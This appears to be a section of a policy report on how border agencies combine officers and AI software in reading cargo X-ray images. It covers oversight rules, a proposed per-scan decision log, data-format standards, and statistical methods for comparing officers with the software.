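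IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that OMB's examples of high-impact AI include trade-policy enforcement and certain law-enforcement activities. An agency can still decide that a particular use doesn't qualify, so the classification of X-ray software depends on how CBP uses it and may differ between ports that run the same program.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, publishes its classifications in an inventory, which listed 83 CBP uses of AI in 2025 but does not always explain how they were classified. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that CBP had downgraded a traveller identity app from high-impact without giving a reason and had deleted the details of the app's risk management. DHS rated some other systems as not affecting rights because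 a person reviews their output. Just Security criticises this reasoning because people tend to defer to software.

Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* lists the minimum practices for AI classified as high-impact, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, and training for the people who use the output. Agencies must also offer affected people a way to appeal. An appeal makes sense for a seizure, but a driver whose truck is referred will usually have left before anyone could hear one. OMB told agencies to stop using high-impact systems that did not comply by 3 April 2026. It exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices, but still expects agencies to follow them where practicable.

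### A US proposal to use civilian image readers

Some members of Congress want to let trained staff without law-enforcement powers read the images. Under the U.S. Senate's *Border Enforcement, Security, and Trade Facilitation Act of 2025* (2025), "image technicians" at five regional command centres would recommend either release or further inspection. They would be federal employees, not contractors. A supervising CBP officer would make the final decision to release or refer a vehicle or its cargo.

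Reading an image takes skill but no power to detain or search anyone, so there is no obvious reason to reserve the job for officers. But officers may learn from searches how smugglers hide things, and technicians would miss that experience. The bill would partly make up for this by giving the more senior technicians intelligence on smuggling methods from CBP's National Targeting Center. All technicians would also be trained every year and tested on their accuracy and speed annually.

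The supervisor's final decision would probably matter much more for referrals than for releases. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Border Enforcement, Security, and Trade (BEST) Facilitation Act of 2024* (2024) includes a Congressional Budget Office estimate for an earlier version of the bill with 12 command centres. The office estimated that CBP would need 200 technicians and 40 supervisors and support staff. The document puts the total cost at $168 million over 2024–2029.

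Even if all 40 were supervisors, each would oversee five technicians. At two minutes an image, five technicians read 150 images an hour, so a supervisor would have 24 seconds to check each one. If the technicians recommended referrals at the same rate as the officers at the example port, a supervisor who checked only the referrals would see about five an hour and have nearly 13 minutes for each. In practice, the technicians would decide most releases.

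The bill would at least produce useful evidence, because CBP would have to report to Congress every six months on how well technicians perform compared with officers doing the same work, and on changes in seizures and waiting times. A similar comparison for image software would also help.

The proposal has made little progress. The Senate committee approved the earlier version 11 to 2 in April 2024, but it did not become law. Senators introduced the current bill on 13 February 2025 and referred it to the same committee that day. LegiScan's *US SB578* (2025) showed no further action as of 2 September 2026. The House version was still in a subcommittee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *BEST Facilitation Act* (2025). Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

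### What an officer needs to stay in control

An officer who approves every decision may still have no influence on the outcome. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it. This is a sensible standard for cargo software even where the Act doesn't require it. To meet it, an officer needs enough time, the right information and the authority to disagree.

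Time is the easiest to check. Suppose the software at the example port clears 69,860 images a year and an officer has to confirm each clearance. This takes about 2,330 hours at two minutes an image and 97 hours at five seconds, and either way every clearance has an officer's name on it. Five seconds gives the officer little real control over a mixed load, though it may be enough to notice that a supposedly empty container is full.

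The officer needs to see the full original image and the declaration, and to know what kind of flag the software has raised and how often such flags are right. When the software clears an image, the officer should at least know which kinds of contraband it cannot detect in that type of cargo.

An officer has authority only if disagreeing with the software changes what happens. Officers should be able to refer an unflagged truck for a search, or pass a flagged one, without asking a supervisor, unless the port has openly decided that certain flags always lead to a search. The port can reasonably ask for a one-line reason, but if overruling the software takes ten minutes of paperwork and agreeing takes one click, many officers will agree. Targets for images read per hour can have the same effect.

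A high rate of agreement between officers and the software doesn't show whether officers are making the decisions themselves. At the example port, the two would agree on about 92% of images even if their errors were independent, because both pass nearly everything. As with compliance, it is more useful to measure how often officers overrule the software when it is wrong.

### Whether an officer should make every clearance

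An officer's decision to clear an image can add less than people expect. Officers working alone at the example port pass nearly 97,000 images a year, 80 of which contain contraband. They usually record no reason beyond "not suspicious", so if someone later asked why a particular truck got through, the port could often say only that nothing looked wrong. The software's clearances are slightly safer, with contraband in about 1 in 1,600 compared with 1 in 1,200 for the officers, although this is partly because it flags more images. The software also applies the same threshold at all hours, and the port can rerun it on the same image to check the result.

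This is a good argument against requiring an officer to confirm clearances that nobody has time to check. It is a weaker argument for no longer having officers read the images themselves, because an officer may notice something the software was never built to find, and because of the risk of repeated misses described earlier. The argument also depends on error rates. A port that hasn't measured them on its own traffic can't know whether its software clears images as safely as its officers do.

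When software clears images alone, as the UK's Border Force has considered, the final decision passes to whoever chose the alarm threshold and the types of cargo it applies to. The port should name that person in writing and give them the power to suspend automatic clearance immediately. Otherwise, after a serious miss, officers can blame the software and managers can say that officers were in charge.

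Officers should have more control over opening an item. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs cites CBP figures of 8 minutes for a scanner examination and 120 minutes for a physical one. Even if a flag sends a truck to secondary inspection automatically, an officer there can start with the quicker checks before deciding whether to unload it.

Officers should make all decisions about seizures and penalties. They have to consider what the search found and what the driver or importer says about it, and judge whether a wrong description of the goods was fraud or a typing error. Even the best software can't determine these things from an X-ray image.

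## Recording what the software, the officer and the search each found

To judge whether its officers and software make good decisions, a port has to link each decision to what the search found. It can do this in a joint log, with one record per scan that covers everything from when the item goes through the scanner until the port closes the case. A port may already hold most of this information, but in separate places, with the image in the scanner, the score in the vendor's software and the seizure report in a case file.

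### One record per scan

The table lists the fields and fills them in for an invented trailer at the example port. The port asks officers to decide before they see the flag.

| Field | What to record | Invented record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scan | Scan number, time, scanner and lane | 0417-3382; 17 April 2026, 09:42; lane 3 |
| Item | Vehicle or container number, declaration number, declared goods | Trailer TR-5521; declaration 88-20417; ceramic tiles |
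| Image | Link to the original file, and any unreadable areas | Stored; dark area above the rear axle |
| Software | Version of each algorithm that ran, and its threshold | Anomaly detector 4.2; threshold 1.64 |
| Software output | Raw score, type of flag, position of the marked area | 2.10; "altered structure"; box on the front wall |
| Display | Whether, when and in what form the officer saw the flag | Box, at 09:44:06, after the first verdict |
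| First verdict | Officer's code, verdict, time, any area the officer marked | Officer 17; not suspicious; 09:44:05, after 105 seconds |
| Final verdict | Verdict and time after seeing the flag | Not suspicious; 09:44:31 |
| Reason for overruling | A code from a short list, plus a line of text if needed | "Harmless explanation": repair to the wall |
| Referral | Who or what sent the item for inspection, and why | Booth officer; driver's route did not match the documents |
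| Search | Methods, areas opened, duration, whether the team saw the flag | Dog; rear third unloaded; 50 minutes; team did not see the flag |
| Outcome | What the team found, and where | Nothing found, partial search |
| Corrections | Dated additions, with their source | 19 April: police found 12 kg of cocaine behind the front wall; port's seal unbroken |

The software flagged the right place, the officer overruled it for a plausible reason, and the search team unloaded the wrong end of the trailer. If the port had recorded only "flagged, searched, clean", the flag would count as a false alarm. The unbroken seal makes it unlikely that someone loaded the drugs after the scan.

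The port should keep the score of every image, including those below the threshold, so that it can test a lower threshold later. The system should lock the officer's first verdict before displaying the software's flag. The log should keep every reason for a referral. CBP's count of seizures in which a portal was "involved" would be much easier to interpret with these reasons. Corrections should leave the original entry in place, so that a reviewer can see what the search team believed on the day.

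Most of the record needs no typing, because the scanner, the software and the image viewer can fill in the technical fields and the times. Officers add their verdicts, a reason when they overrule a flag, and a short form after each search. Officers at the example port request 3,114 searches a year, so if each form takes two minutes, the forms would add about 100 hours of work a year, compared with more than 3,300 hours for reading the images.

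### What a port can learn from the log

The port can use the raw scores to work out what the software would have flagged in a year's traffic at a different threshold. Suppose the example port considers raising its threshold to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2%. It could calculate that flags would fall from 5,130 to about 2,100, and check which of the known finds would no longer have been flagged. The invented trailer, which scored 2.10, would still be flagged at the 2% setting (a threshold of 2.05) but not at the 1% setting (2.33).

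A lower threshold is harder to assess. Lowering it to give a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about 5,000 more images. If the port had searched only what its officers marked, and their errors were independent of the software's, it would have search results for only about 160 of those images. The replay would then estimate the extra workload well but the extra finds very poorly.

A port that stores the original images can also test a new version of the software on them before installing it. This test cannot show how officers would have reacted to flags they never saw. If each image takes up 50 megabytes, storing 100,000 scans a year requires 5 terabytes annually.

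The log can also list the images on which the officer's first verdict and the software disagreed. The example port would have about 650 of these a month, which a supervisor could review in about 11 hours at a minute each. Patterns in this list are often more useful than single cases. For example, if half of the overruled flags are for refrigerated trailers, the software may be mistaking cooling units for hidden compartments, which its developers can probably fix.

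The port can measure how often officers overrule flags much more precisely than how often they are right to do so. If five officers share the work equally, each sees about 980 flags a year on images they had passed, or 98 for each of ten cargo types if the flags are split evenly. For an officer who overrules 80% of the flags on one type, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. But only about one of those 98 images contains contraband, which is too few to judge the officer's decisions.

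When contraband turns up after a release, the port can use the record to find the step that failed. A reviewer would first check whether the contraband is visible in the stored image. If it is, the reviewer would then check the score, whether the officer saw the flag, the verdicts, and the area searched. Each failure needs a different remedy. For the invented trailer, retraining the software would not help, because it had flagged the right place. Showing the search team the flagged area would help, even when the referral had another cause.

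The log may also help expose corruption. Nwachukwu lists insider threats among the UK Border Force's operational problems. An officer working for smugglers might pass a company's trucks despite high scores, open their images for only a few seconds, or withdraw a suspicion without giving a reason. None of this proves dishonesty, and a port that checks many companies will find coincidences. Suppose images go to five officers at random, and 1,000 companies have each had three flagged trucks that an officer passed. For about 40 of them, the same officer will have passed all three by chance. For a company with eight such trucks, the chance is about 1 in 78,000, so that pattern would justify an investigation.

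This reasoning fails if officers can choose their images, or if a company's trucks always arrive during the same shift, so the log should also record how each image reached the officer who read it. Assigning images at random makes collusion harder, because a smuggler can't know who will read the scan.

Finally, developers can use the log's labelled images to train software. Each label should give the position of any contraband in the image, and the port should label images of unsearched items "unknown" instead of "clean". Officers working alone at the example port pass 80 of the 200 items with contraband. If developers treated every item the officers passed as clean, 40% of the images with contraband would be mislabelled. These would also be the images that officers find hardest, where software could help most.

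### What the log cannot show

When the software's result appears together with the image, the log contains no verdict that the officer reached unaided. If the port uses the random split suggested earlier, the display field shows which images have an unaided verdict. Reading times show how long an image stayed open but not where the officer looked.

The log also can't show contraband that nobody found. If nobody searched an item, the port should leave its outcome field empty. Error rates calculated only from searched items are subject to verification bias, which a later section covers.

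### Entries that make the log misleading

Many outcome fields could end up as a choice between "positive" and "negative", which is too vague. If the software flags a suspected pistol and officers find undeclared perfume, a "positive" result makes the pistol detector look better than it is. A short list of codes avoids this:

| Outcome code | When to use it |
| --- | --- |
| Contraband in the marked area | The team found contraband where the software or officer had marked the image |
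| Contraband elsewhere | The team found it in another part of the item |
| Other irregularity | For example, undeclared legal goods or a wrong tariff code |
| Harmless cause | The team found what caused the suspicion, and it was legal |
| Nothing found, full search | The team opened every area that could hold contraband |
| Nothing found, partial search | The team left some areas unopened |

One search may need two codes. If a box marks a legitimate repair and the team finds cigarettes at the other end of the trailer, the log should have one code for the harmless cause of the box and another for the contraband found elsewhere.

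Partial searches distort the records most when officers log them as clean. Suppose a third of the searches at the example port are partial and miss half of the contraband. Of the 120 items with contraband that officers correctly refer, 20 would then be recorded as false alarms, and the officers' PPV would appear to be 3.2% instead of 3.9%. If developers trained the software on those outcomes, the training data would include 20 loads of contraband labelled as normal.

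Without version numbers in the log, a port can't tell whether an update helped. If one version has a false-alarm rate of 5% for six months and the next has 2% for the other six, the yearly average of 3.5% describes neither version. Updates may be frequent. In DHS's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Integration (NII-I) Anomaly Detection Algorithm Statement of Work (SOW)* (2023), CBP asks vendors to retrain their models when the models or the data drift, and to keep adapting them to smugglers' methods. If officers follow more flags because an update made the flags more accurate, a port that doesn't record the version might think its officers had become more obedient.

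### Officers who fear the log

An officer who expects a reprimand for every correct flag they overrule can avoid trouble by agreeing with the software. Referrals would rise, disagreements would disappear from the log, and the port would lose its officers' independent judgement. Officers might also choose whichever reason code attracts the fewest questions. Nwachukwu's slides list resistance to change as a challenge for automated detection but don't link it to monitoring.

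Ranking officers by their finds would be unfair as well as harmful. If five equally skilled officers shared the images at the example port, each would find an average of 24 items a year. By chance alone, the top officer would typically find about 11 more than the bottom one in a year. A manager who used these counts to decide whom to reward or retrain would be responding mostly to luck.

Before it starts recording, the port should set limits on how the log is used. Reports to managers could cover teams, with codes in place of names. A trainer could discuss individual cases with the officer privately, without passing them on for appraisals or pay decisions. The port still needs to identify an officer when it suspects corruption, so a separate integrity unit could hold the list that links codes to names and use it only after recording a reason.

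Officers should be able to see their own records and add corrections. A good log can also protect them, for example by showing that an image was too dark to read or that a supervisor released a truck the officer had wanted to search.

### The planned US platform and viewer

CBP's older scanners can't produce such a record. According to GAO, CBP's stand-alone systems work only with each vendor's own interface and can't attach officers' decisions or other metadata to a scan. In 2019, CBP set up a programme to connect its large scanners, and the programme is now buying two main components.

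The first is a common integration platform, which would collect data from all vendors' machines. The programme's 2024 requirements list four capabilities: automatic links between scans and manifests or other law-enforcement information, real-time transfer of images from any portal to CBP's cloud, remote image review, and remote monitoring of the scanners. A common viewer would then let officers read images from any large scanner at a single terminal, and should solve the problem with attaching decisions.

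These plans cover the images and verdicts in the joint log better than the search results. The links to law-enforcement systems could bring in search results, but GAO's description doesn't mention them, nor does it mention recording when an officer saw a flag or which parts of a vehicle the search team opened. CBP would have to specify these fields, or it could end up with an archive of images and verdicts that can't be used to check whether the software or the officer was right.

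CBP has sought a common viewer since at least 2017. Its first solicitations for the viewer and the platform closed in January 2025. HigherGov's *Definitive Contract 70B04C25C00000042* (2025), a copy of the federal contract record, shows that S2 Global, one of two bidders, won a contract for both that September. The contract is worth up to $53.965 million and could run until September 2030, but CBP initially committed only $1.5 million. The first period ended on 1 September 2026, and the record, last modified in September 2025, doesn't show whether CBP extended it. In January 2026, Sabatino still said new funding would make it possible to integrate the systems.

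CBP's performance measures do not fill this gap. In 2015, CBP set three measures for its scanners: availability, inspection of all high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, and "100 percent inspection" of targeted cargo and mail. GAO found that CBP had never clearly defined the last two, and officials told GAO they didn't know what the third one meant. By January 2026, CBP had replaced both with the average length of a breakdown and the average time between breakdowns, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. All the measures now track how reliably the scanners run, so a scanner could meet every target even if officers missed all the contraband in its images.

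CBP also can't leave the measurement to its vendors. Its 2023 statement of work allows contractors to check or tune scanners against real outcomes only on CBP's own systems, unless CBP authorises otherwise. In the same document, CBP asks vendors to support automated, continuous performance measurement. Without search results, such measurement can cover speed and the number of flags, but not detection.

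The UK plans a similar system, ScanApp, which Hart describes as a single interface for the scanning process, with links to other systems for making and recording decisions.

### The Unified File Format

Recording these findings is difficult partly because scanner manufacturers have used different data formats. *Image format standardization* (Norton and Menon, 2017) describes how each company's machine produced proprietary data that needed its own workstation or software and separate training. The World Customs Organization (WCO) and several manufacturers therefore developed the Unified File Format (UFF), which different companies' viewers can open.

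In a first test, Dutch Customs gave each of four manufacturers 15 images from its scanners. Filipova (2019), in *Customs and industry collaborate to develop a unified file format*, reports that the manufacturers converted them to the unified format with few or no errors and that any of the four viewers could display the results. Six other customs administrations then took part in a pilot and said the converted images were as good as the originals. These tests show that the format preserves images, but they didn't test whether an officer's verdict or a search result could be included with them.

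The WCO released the first operational version, UFF 2.0, in July 2019. WCO's *UFF 3.0.0* (2025) reports that many administrations, including those of the UK and the US, have since required it in their tenders. EU members must also do so to get money from a 1-billion-euro fund for customs equipment. Nwachukwu describes a UK project to convert old freight scans to the format, which would make them easier to use for training.

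The format carries the image, and according to Filipova its specification also covers structured data in XML (a text format that software can read), digital signatures, and the merging of datasets. WCO's *Unified File Format Development Program* (2017) planned for exports to include "result data post inspection", which could mean either the image reader's verdict or the result of a physical search. The newer version, UFF 3.0.0, adds data for machine learning, readings from radiation detectors, and metadata that lets systems exchange scans as messages instead of copying files. A standard interface for sending the data is still to come.

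None of these accounts mentions the alarm threshold, the time the officer saw a flag, the reason for overruling it, or the extent of a search. A port that asks only for "UFF compliance" therefore can't assume it will get a joint log. It should check the technical specification against its own list of fields and add any missing fields to the contract as separate requirements.

Even if the format had room for every field, the outcomes would be better kept in a separate database, linked by the scan number. Search results and corrections may arrive days after the scan, and changing a digitally signed file would invalidate its signature. A separate database leaves the original image intact, and each later entry can have its own date and author.

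Ports that scan baggage and parcels may also come across DICOS, another data standard for security screening. NEMA's *Digital Imaging and Communications in Security Information Object Definitions* (2024) covers X-ray and CT images and threat assessments, so it has a defined place for at least some of the software's output. DICOS records would still need to be linked to the customs declaration and the search.

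### Dutch Customs and shared images

Dutch Customs has been collecting and labelling X-ray images since 2020 to train its own software, according to its slides *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023). By then it had trained algorithms to recognise the 300 most common types of goods in containers, six kinds of parcel goods that importers often undervalue, and pills in the post. Another algorithm looked for anomalies associated with drugs in refrigerated containers. Dutch Customs had tried algorithms outside live operations and planned "semi-operational" tests for autumn 2023. The slides give no error rates.

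Its list of needs includes a development environment that connects images, declarations and inspection results, which is close to the joint log. The list also includes combining images with declarations during live operations, and offering fully automated, partly automated and human interpretation in one interface. A shared interface would make it easier to compare ways of combining software and officers on the same traffic, provided the log recorded which mode each officer was using.

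No single administration has many images of rare contraband. If 6 of the 120 finds at the example port were firearms, seven similar ports could together collect 42 firearm images a year. In November 2022, Dutch Customs began working with the American, Australian, Belgian, British, Canadian and New Zealand administrations to share data and train algorithms. Dutch Customs was particularly interested in labelled images of seizures.

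In July 2023, the group still had basic questions to settle, including how to label images so that others could use them, what the metadata should contain, and how to find out which administration had which images. Some pairs of countries have since shared images. WCO's *TEG-NII marks a major milestone in the Unified File Format development* (2024) reports that the Netherlands, Australia and Kenya described their experience of doing so to the WCO's expert group on scanning.

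The group also had to work out how secret the labelled images were and how to transfer them securely. A collection of images that officers or software misread would show smugglers which hiding places work. The joint log needs the same protection.

Countries that share search outcomes also need to define them in the same way. If one country records a container as clean after a dog has walked around it, and another does so only after unloading everything, software trained on both countries' records will treat the two labels as equally reliable. Each shared image should therefore come with the search method as well as the result.

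## Working out who was right when the search result is known

With a joint log, a port can compare the officer's first verdict and the software's flag with what the search found. The officer and the software can each be right or wrong, and the item can contain contraband or be clean. These eight combinations require different responses.

### The eight-cell table

| Item | Officer | Software | What the port should do |
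| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraband | Right | Right | Check that both marked the right place, and keep the image for training |
| Contraband | Right | Wrong | Send the image to the developers, and don't let the software clear such loads alone |
| Contraband | Wrong | Right | Go through the image with the officer, and look for patterns in the reasons for overruling |
| Contraband | Wrong | Wrong | Find out how the contraband came to light, and whether the image shows it at all |
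| Clean | Right | Right | Nothing, apart from occasional random checks |
| Clean | Right | Wrong | Group the false flags by cause, and have the developers fix the commonest |
| Clean | Wrong | Right | Add the harmless object to officer training |
| Clean | Wrong | Wrong | Check how thorough the search was |

The hypothetical trailer from the previous section belongs in the third row, because the software flagged the wall that hid the cocaine and the officer overruled it.

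If the officer and the software both missed contraband, the port should check the stored image. If the contraband is visible, both the officer training and the software need improvement. If it lay behind a dark area, neither the officer nor the software made a mistake, and the port needs a second viewing angle or a rule for searching loads that its scanner can't penetrate.

The result in the last row should be doubted more than it usually is. At the example port, officers and software both mark 234 items a year, and 84 of these contain contraband. If the teams searched all 234 only partially and missed the contraband in half of those 84, they would record 192 items as clean, and 42 of the 192 (22%) would still contain contraband. The same calculation gives 0.6% for items that only the software marked. A second, fuller search therefore makes sense when the officer and the software marked the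 same spot and the first team left part of the load unopened.

The port also has to define "right", and the outcome codes from the previous section can help. It can count contraband found anywhere in the item as a success when judging search decisions, but should count only contraband in the marked area for training and for comparing readers. Each table should exclude partial searches that found nothing and cover only one software version at one threshold.

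### 33,819 airport bags

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, published nearly all the counts needed for such a table. They collected 33,819 X-ray images from the checkpoints of a hub airport, along with the decisions more than 100 inspectors had made on them at work. They ran detection software on the same images and asked a screening expert to judge both sets of decisions.

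| Who rejected the bag | Contraband | Clean | Share with contraband |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector and software | 7,448 | 479 | 94% |
| Inspector only | 339 | 745 | 31% |
| Software only | 840 | 4,473 | 16% |
| Neither | None reported | 19,495 | Unknown |

The software was right in 840 of the 5,313 cases that it alone flagged, and inspectors were right in 339 of the 1,084 that they alone flagged. A case flagged only by an inspector was therefore about twice as likely to be flagged correctly, but the cases flagged only by the software included more of the contraband.

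These counts also give the error rates for each reader and for the "either" and "both" rules. The last column applies those rates to traffic in which only 0.2% of items contain contraband, as at the example port.

| Reader or rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | PPV in the study | PPV at a 0.2% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors alone | 90.3% | 4.9% | 86% | 3.6% |
| Software alone | 96.1% | 19.7% | 63% | 1.0% |
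| "Either" rule | 100% | 22.6% | 60% | 0.9% |
| "Both" rule | 86.3% | 1.9% | 94% | 8.3% |

The 100% follows from the way the table is built. It has no entry for contraband that both the software and the inspector missed, so at least one of them rejected every item counted as contraband. Huang and colleagues write that the expert reviewed the images in the dataset, but they don't say whether the expert separately checked the 19,495 bags that both had cleared. If so, finding no contraband there would be surprising, because with miss rates of 9.7% and 3.9% and unrelated errors, about 33 bags with contraband should have got past both. The software was also weak on rare items such as knives, so it would probably have cleared many of those that an inspector missed.

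Even a small share of missed contraband among the bags that both the inspectors and the software cleared would change the results. If 1% of these bags had contained contraband, sensitivity would be 88.3% for the inspectors, 93.9% for the software, and 97.8% for the "either" rule.

The "both" rule, which Huang and colleagues call "Clear-priority", has a different problem. Under this rule, an inspector reviews the bags that the software rejects and can clear them. Huang and colleagues report that it finds 96.1% of the contraband and consider it the better-balanced strategy, but their figure counts as found 840 bags that the software correctly rejected and the inspectors had cleared. Without these, the rule finds 7,448 of 8,627 items, or 86.3%, which is worse than inspectors working alone. However, it cuts the number of images inspectors read by 61%.

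An expert's opinion of an image is also weaker evidence than a search. The expert saw the same X-ray as the inspectors and could miss a hidden object for the same reasons. Only one expert reviewed the images, after the inspectors had made their decisions, and may have known what those decisions were. These limitations matter less for power banks, which made up 82% of the inspectors' rejections, than they would for drugs inside a trailer wall.

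The study shows how to do the calculation, but its error rates are of little use for predicting those in cargo screening. About a quarter of the bags contained prohibited items, mostly common objects with a familiar shape. Since the software ran on stored images, the results also don't show how inspectors would have responded to its flags.

### Why accuracy and hit rate mislead

The hit rate depends on the base rate, as the last two columns of the table above show. Huang and colleagues' "false alarm rate" has the same weakness, because they define it as the share of rejected bags that were clean. This gives 37.4% for the software instead of 19.7%.

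Accuracy and hit rate can also favour the wrong rule. At the example port, with independent errors, the "both" rule classifies 99.7% of items correctly and has a hit rate (PPV) of 36%. The "either" rule classifies 92.1% correctly and has a hit rate of 2.2%. The "both" rule scores higher on each measure, but it finds only 84 of the 200 items with contraband, while the "either" rule finds 176. A rising hit rate, such as the one India reported, could therefore accompany a fall in the amount of contraband found.

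A port should report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together, along with the yearly numbers of finds and needless searches they imply. If one reader has both the higher sensitivity and the lower false-alarm rate, that reader is better and no further comparison is needed.

### Comparing readers who make different trade-offs

In the airport study, the software found more contraband than the inspectors but also raised about four times as many false alarms. It could be better at reading the images, or it could just be rejecting bags on weaker evidence. The usual measure for separating these explanations is d′, and by this measure the inspectors are better, scoring 2.96 to the software's 2.61.

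The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among contraband images as among clean ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) tested this in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. They asked 31 professional airport screeners to read some images as they would at work, and to pass others only if they could recognise every object as harmless. The analysis covers the 21 who became more willing to reject bags under the stricter instruction. These screeners found 79% of the items known from training, with 9% false alarms, when working as usual, and 90%, with 25% false alarms, under the stricter instruction.

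Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if they had become worse at telling contraband from clean bags. Eye tracking suggested otherwise, since they looked at the prohibited items about as often as before. The likelier explanation is that contraband images vary more than clean ones, because some prohibited items are obvious and others are very hard to recognise. A different measure, dₐ, allows for this:

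dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(sensitivity) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, s is the spread of suspicion among clean images divided by the spread among contraband images. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′. With s set to 0.6, the screeners' dₐ hardly changed between the two instructions (2.03 and 2.08). In a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s directly and got an average of 0.54.

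Applying this to the airport study reverses the ranking. With s at 0.5, dₐ is 2.69 for the inspectors and 2.76 for the software. With its threshold raised to match the inspectors' 4.9% false-alarm rate, the software would find 83% of the contraband if s is 1 and 91% if s is 0.5, compared with the inspectors' 90%. The published counts are therefore not enough to determine whether the inspectors or the software read the images better.

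The choice of s also affects earlier estimates for the example port. Officers who relaxed their criterion until they raised as many false alarms as the "either" rule would find about 153 items with s at 1, but only about 137 with s at 0.5. Even if the officers and the software had 104 finds in common, the "either" rule would find 19 more items than the relaxed officers with s at 0.5, compared with 3 more with s at 1. A port that relied on d′ alone could wrongly conclude that telling its officers to be more suspicious would work about as well as the "either" rule.

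Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating the result with s at both 0.5 and 1. If the same reader performs better at both values, the conclusion is fairly safe. They warn that s may be closer to 1 for items that are very hard to detect. A value from cabin baggage may not hold for containers or for software.

The area under the ROC curve can be used without choosing a value of s, but calculating it takes more than one pair of error rates. For the software, the port can get these by trying different thresholds on the stored scores. For officers, the port has to ask how confident they are. Sterchi and colleagues had screeners give a verdict and then rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Together, these answers make ten grades from "surely clean" to "surely contraband", and placing the cut-off between each pair of neighbouring grades gives nine points on the curve. A measure called A′ estimates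 the area from a single pair of error rates, but it failed in the same way as d′.

Collecting confidence ratings makes sense in a test with many contraband images. For routine comparisons, a simpler method is to use the stored scores to set the software's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matches the officers', then count how many of the known finds each flagged. This needs no assumption about s, but the result still depends on which items the port searched.

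### Measuring how well officers use the flags

The eight-cell table compares the officer's first verdict with the software. To judge the arrangement as a whole, the port also needs to know what the officer did after seeing the flag. Two measures cover the images that the officer first passed and the software flagged:

switch rate = correct flags that the officer accepted ÷ all correct flags on those images

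hold-out rate = wrong flags that the officer rejected ÷ all wrong flags on those images

In the earlier example, officers took a second look at flagged images they had passed. They accepted 28 of the 56 correct flags, a switch rate of 50%. They also accepted 629 of the 4,840 wrong flags, so their hold-out rate is 87%.

Researchers also use a "switch fraction", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the software's advice. It measures how much the software influences officers, but not whether that influence helps. The switch fraction for these officers is 13%. Officers who accepted 13% of flags at random would have the same score but would make only 7 or 8 extra finds.

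The two rates have to be read together, because a change in the display can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who were shown examples with the software's advice switched to correct advice more often than people who were shown which features had influenced the advice. But those shown examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation. A port that starts showing officers similar past seizures next to each flag should check for the same effect.

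Calculating either rate requires the officer's first verdict, made before seeing the software's result. Suppose an officer passes a trailer that contains cocaine, and the software hasn't flagged it. If the log holds only the final verdict, the officer appears to have trusted the software too much. But if the officer had decided to pass the trailer before seeing the result, the software did not affect the decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that the older scoring method counts every such case as over-reliance, while newer measures exclude them. In 20 of the 22 studies, people were asked to decide before they saw the advice.

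*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the newer measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which count only cases where the person and the software initially disagreed. A port shouldn't copy them unchanged, because they combine cases where the software flags an item with cases where it doesn't. At the example port, the software correctly contradicts officers on 56 items with contraband and on 2,844 clean items that they wanted to search. If officers rejected all 56 correct flags but withdrew 90% of their own false alarms, their relative AI reliance would still look excellent, at 88%. Ports that let officers withdraw a suspicion should measure those withdrawals separately.

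Neither rate has an established target. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used participants without expertise in the task, and few tracked how people's use of the advice changed over time. The port's own figures will also be imprecise, because with 56 correct flags a year, a 50% switch rate has a margin of error of 13 percentage points even if every outcome is known.

### Learning whom to follow

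Once a port has recorded enough search results, it could use them to decide whether to follow the officer or the software on a given kind of image. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer". *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the standard rule, which is to hand a case to the human expert if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software.

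This rule doesn't work for rare contraband unless it weighs missed contraband and unnecessary searches differently. When the officer and the software disagree at the example port, the item is clean about 99% of the time, so whoever passed it is nearly always right. A rule that only maximised the chance of being right would follow that reader every time, which would make it the same as the "both" rule, and it would find 84 items. The port should instead weigh the chance of contraband against the cost of a search, using the 1% threshold from the earlier cost example.

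The table gives invented figures for a year in which the port searched every item on which the officer and the screening software disagreed. The totals match those used for the example port throughout the report.

| Cargo type | Who objected | Searches | Finds | Share with contraband | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform loads | Software only | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 2.0–4.3% |
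| Uniform loads | Officer only | 900 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.2–1.5% |
| Mixed loads | Software only | 2,600 | 16 | 0.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| Mixed loads | Officer only | 1,380 | 24 | 1.7% | 1.1–2.6% |
| Refrigerated | Software only | 1,296 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.4–1.4% |
| Refrigerated | Officer only | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.4–2.2% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that the port should follow the software on uniform loads and the officers on the other two types. Including the items that both marked, it would do 3,214 searches and make 144 finds, which is 100 more searches and 24 more finds than with officers alone (3,114 searches and 120 finds).

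Given the ranges, the case is solid for searching flagged uniform loads and for acting on officers' suspicions about mixed loads. The case for dropping 900 officer suspicions about uniform loads is weaker because it rests on six finds, and the true share of finds could easily be above 1%. Keeping those searches would be safer and would raise the total to 4,114 searches and 150 finds.

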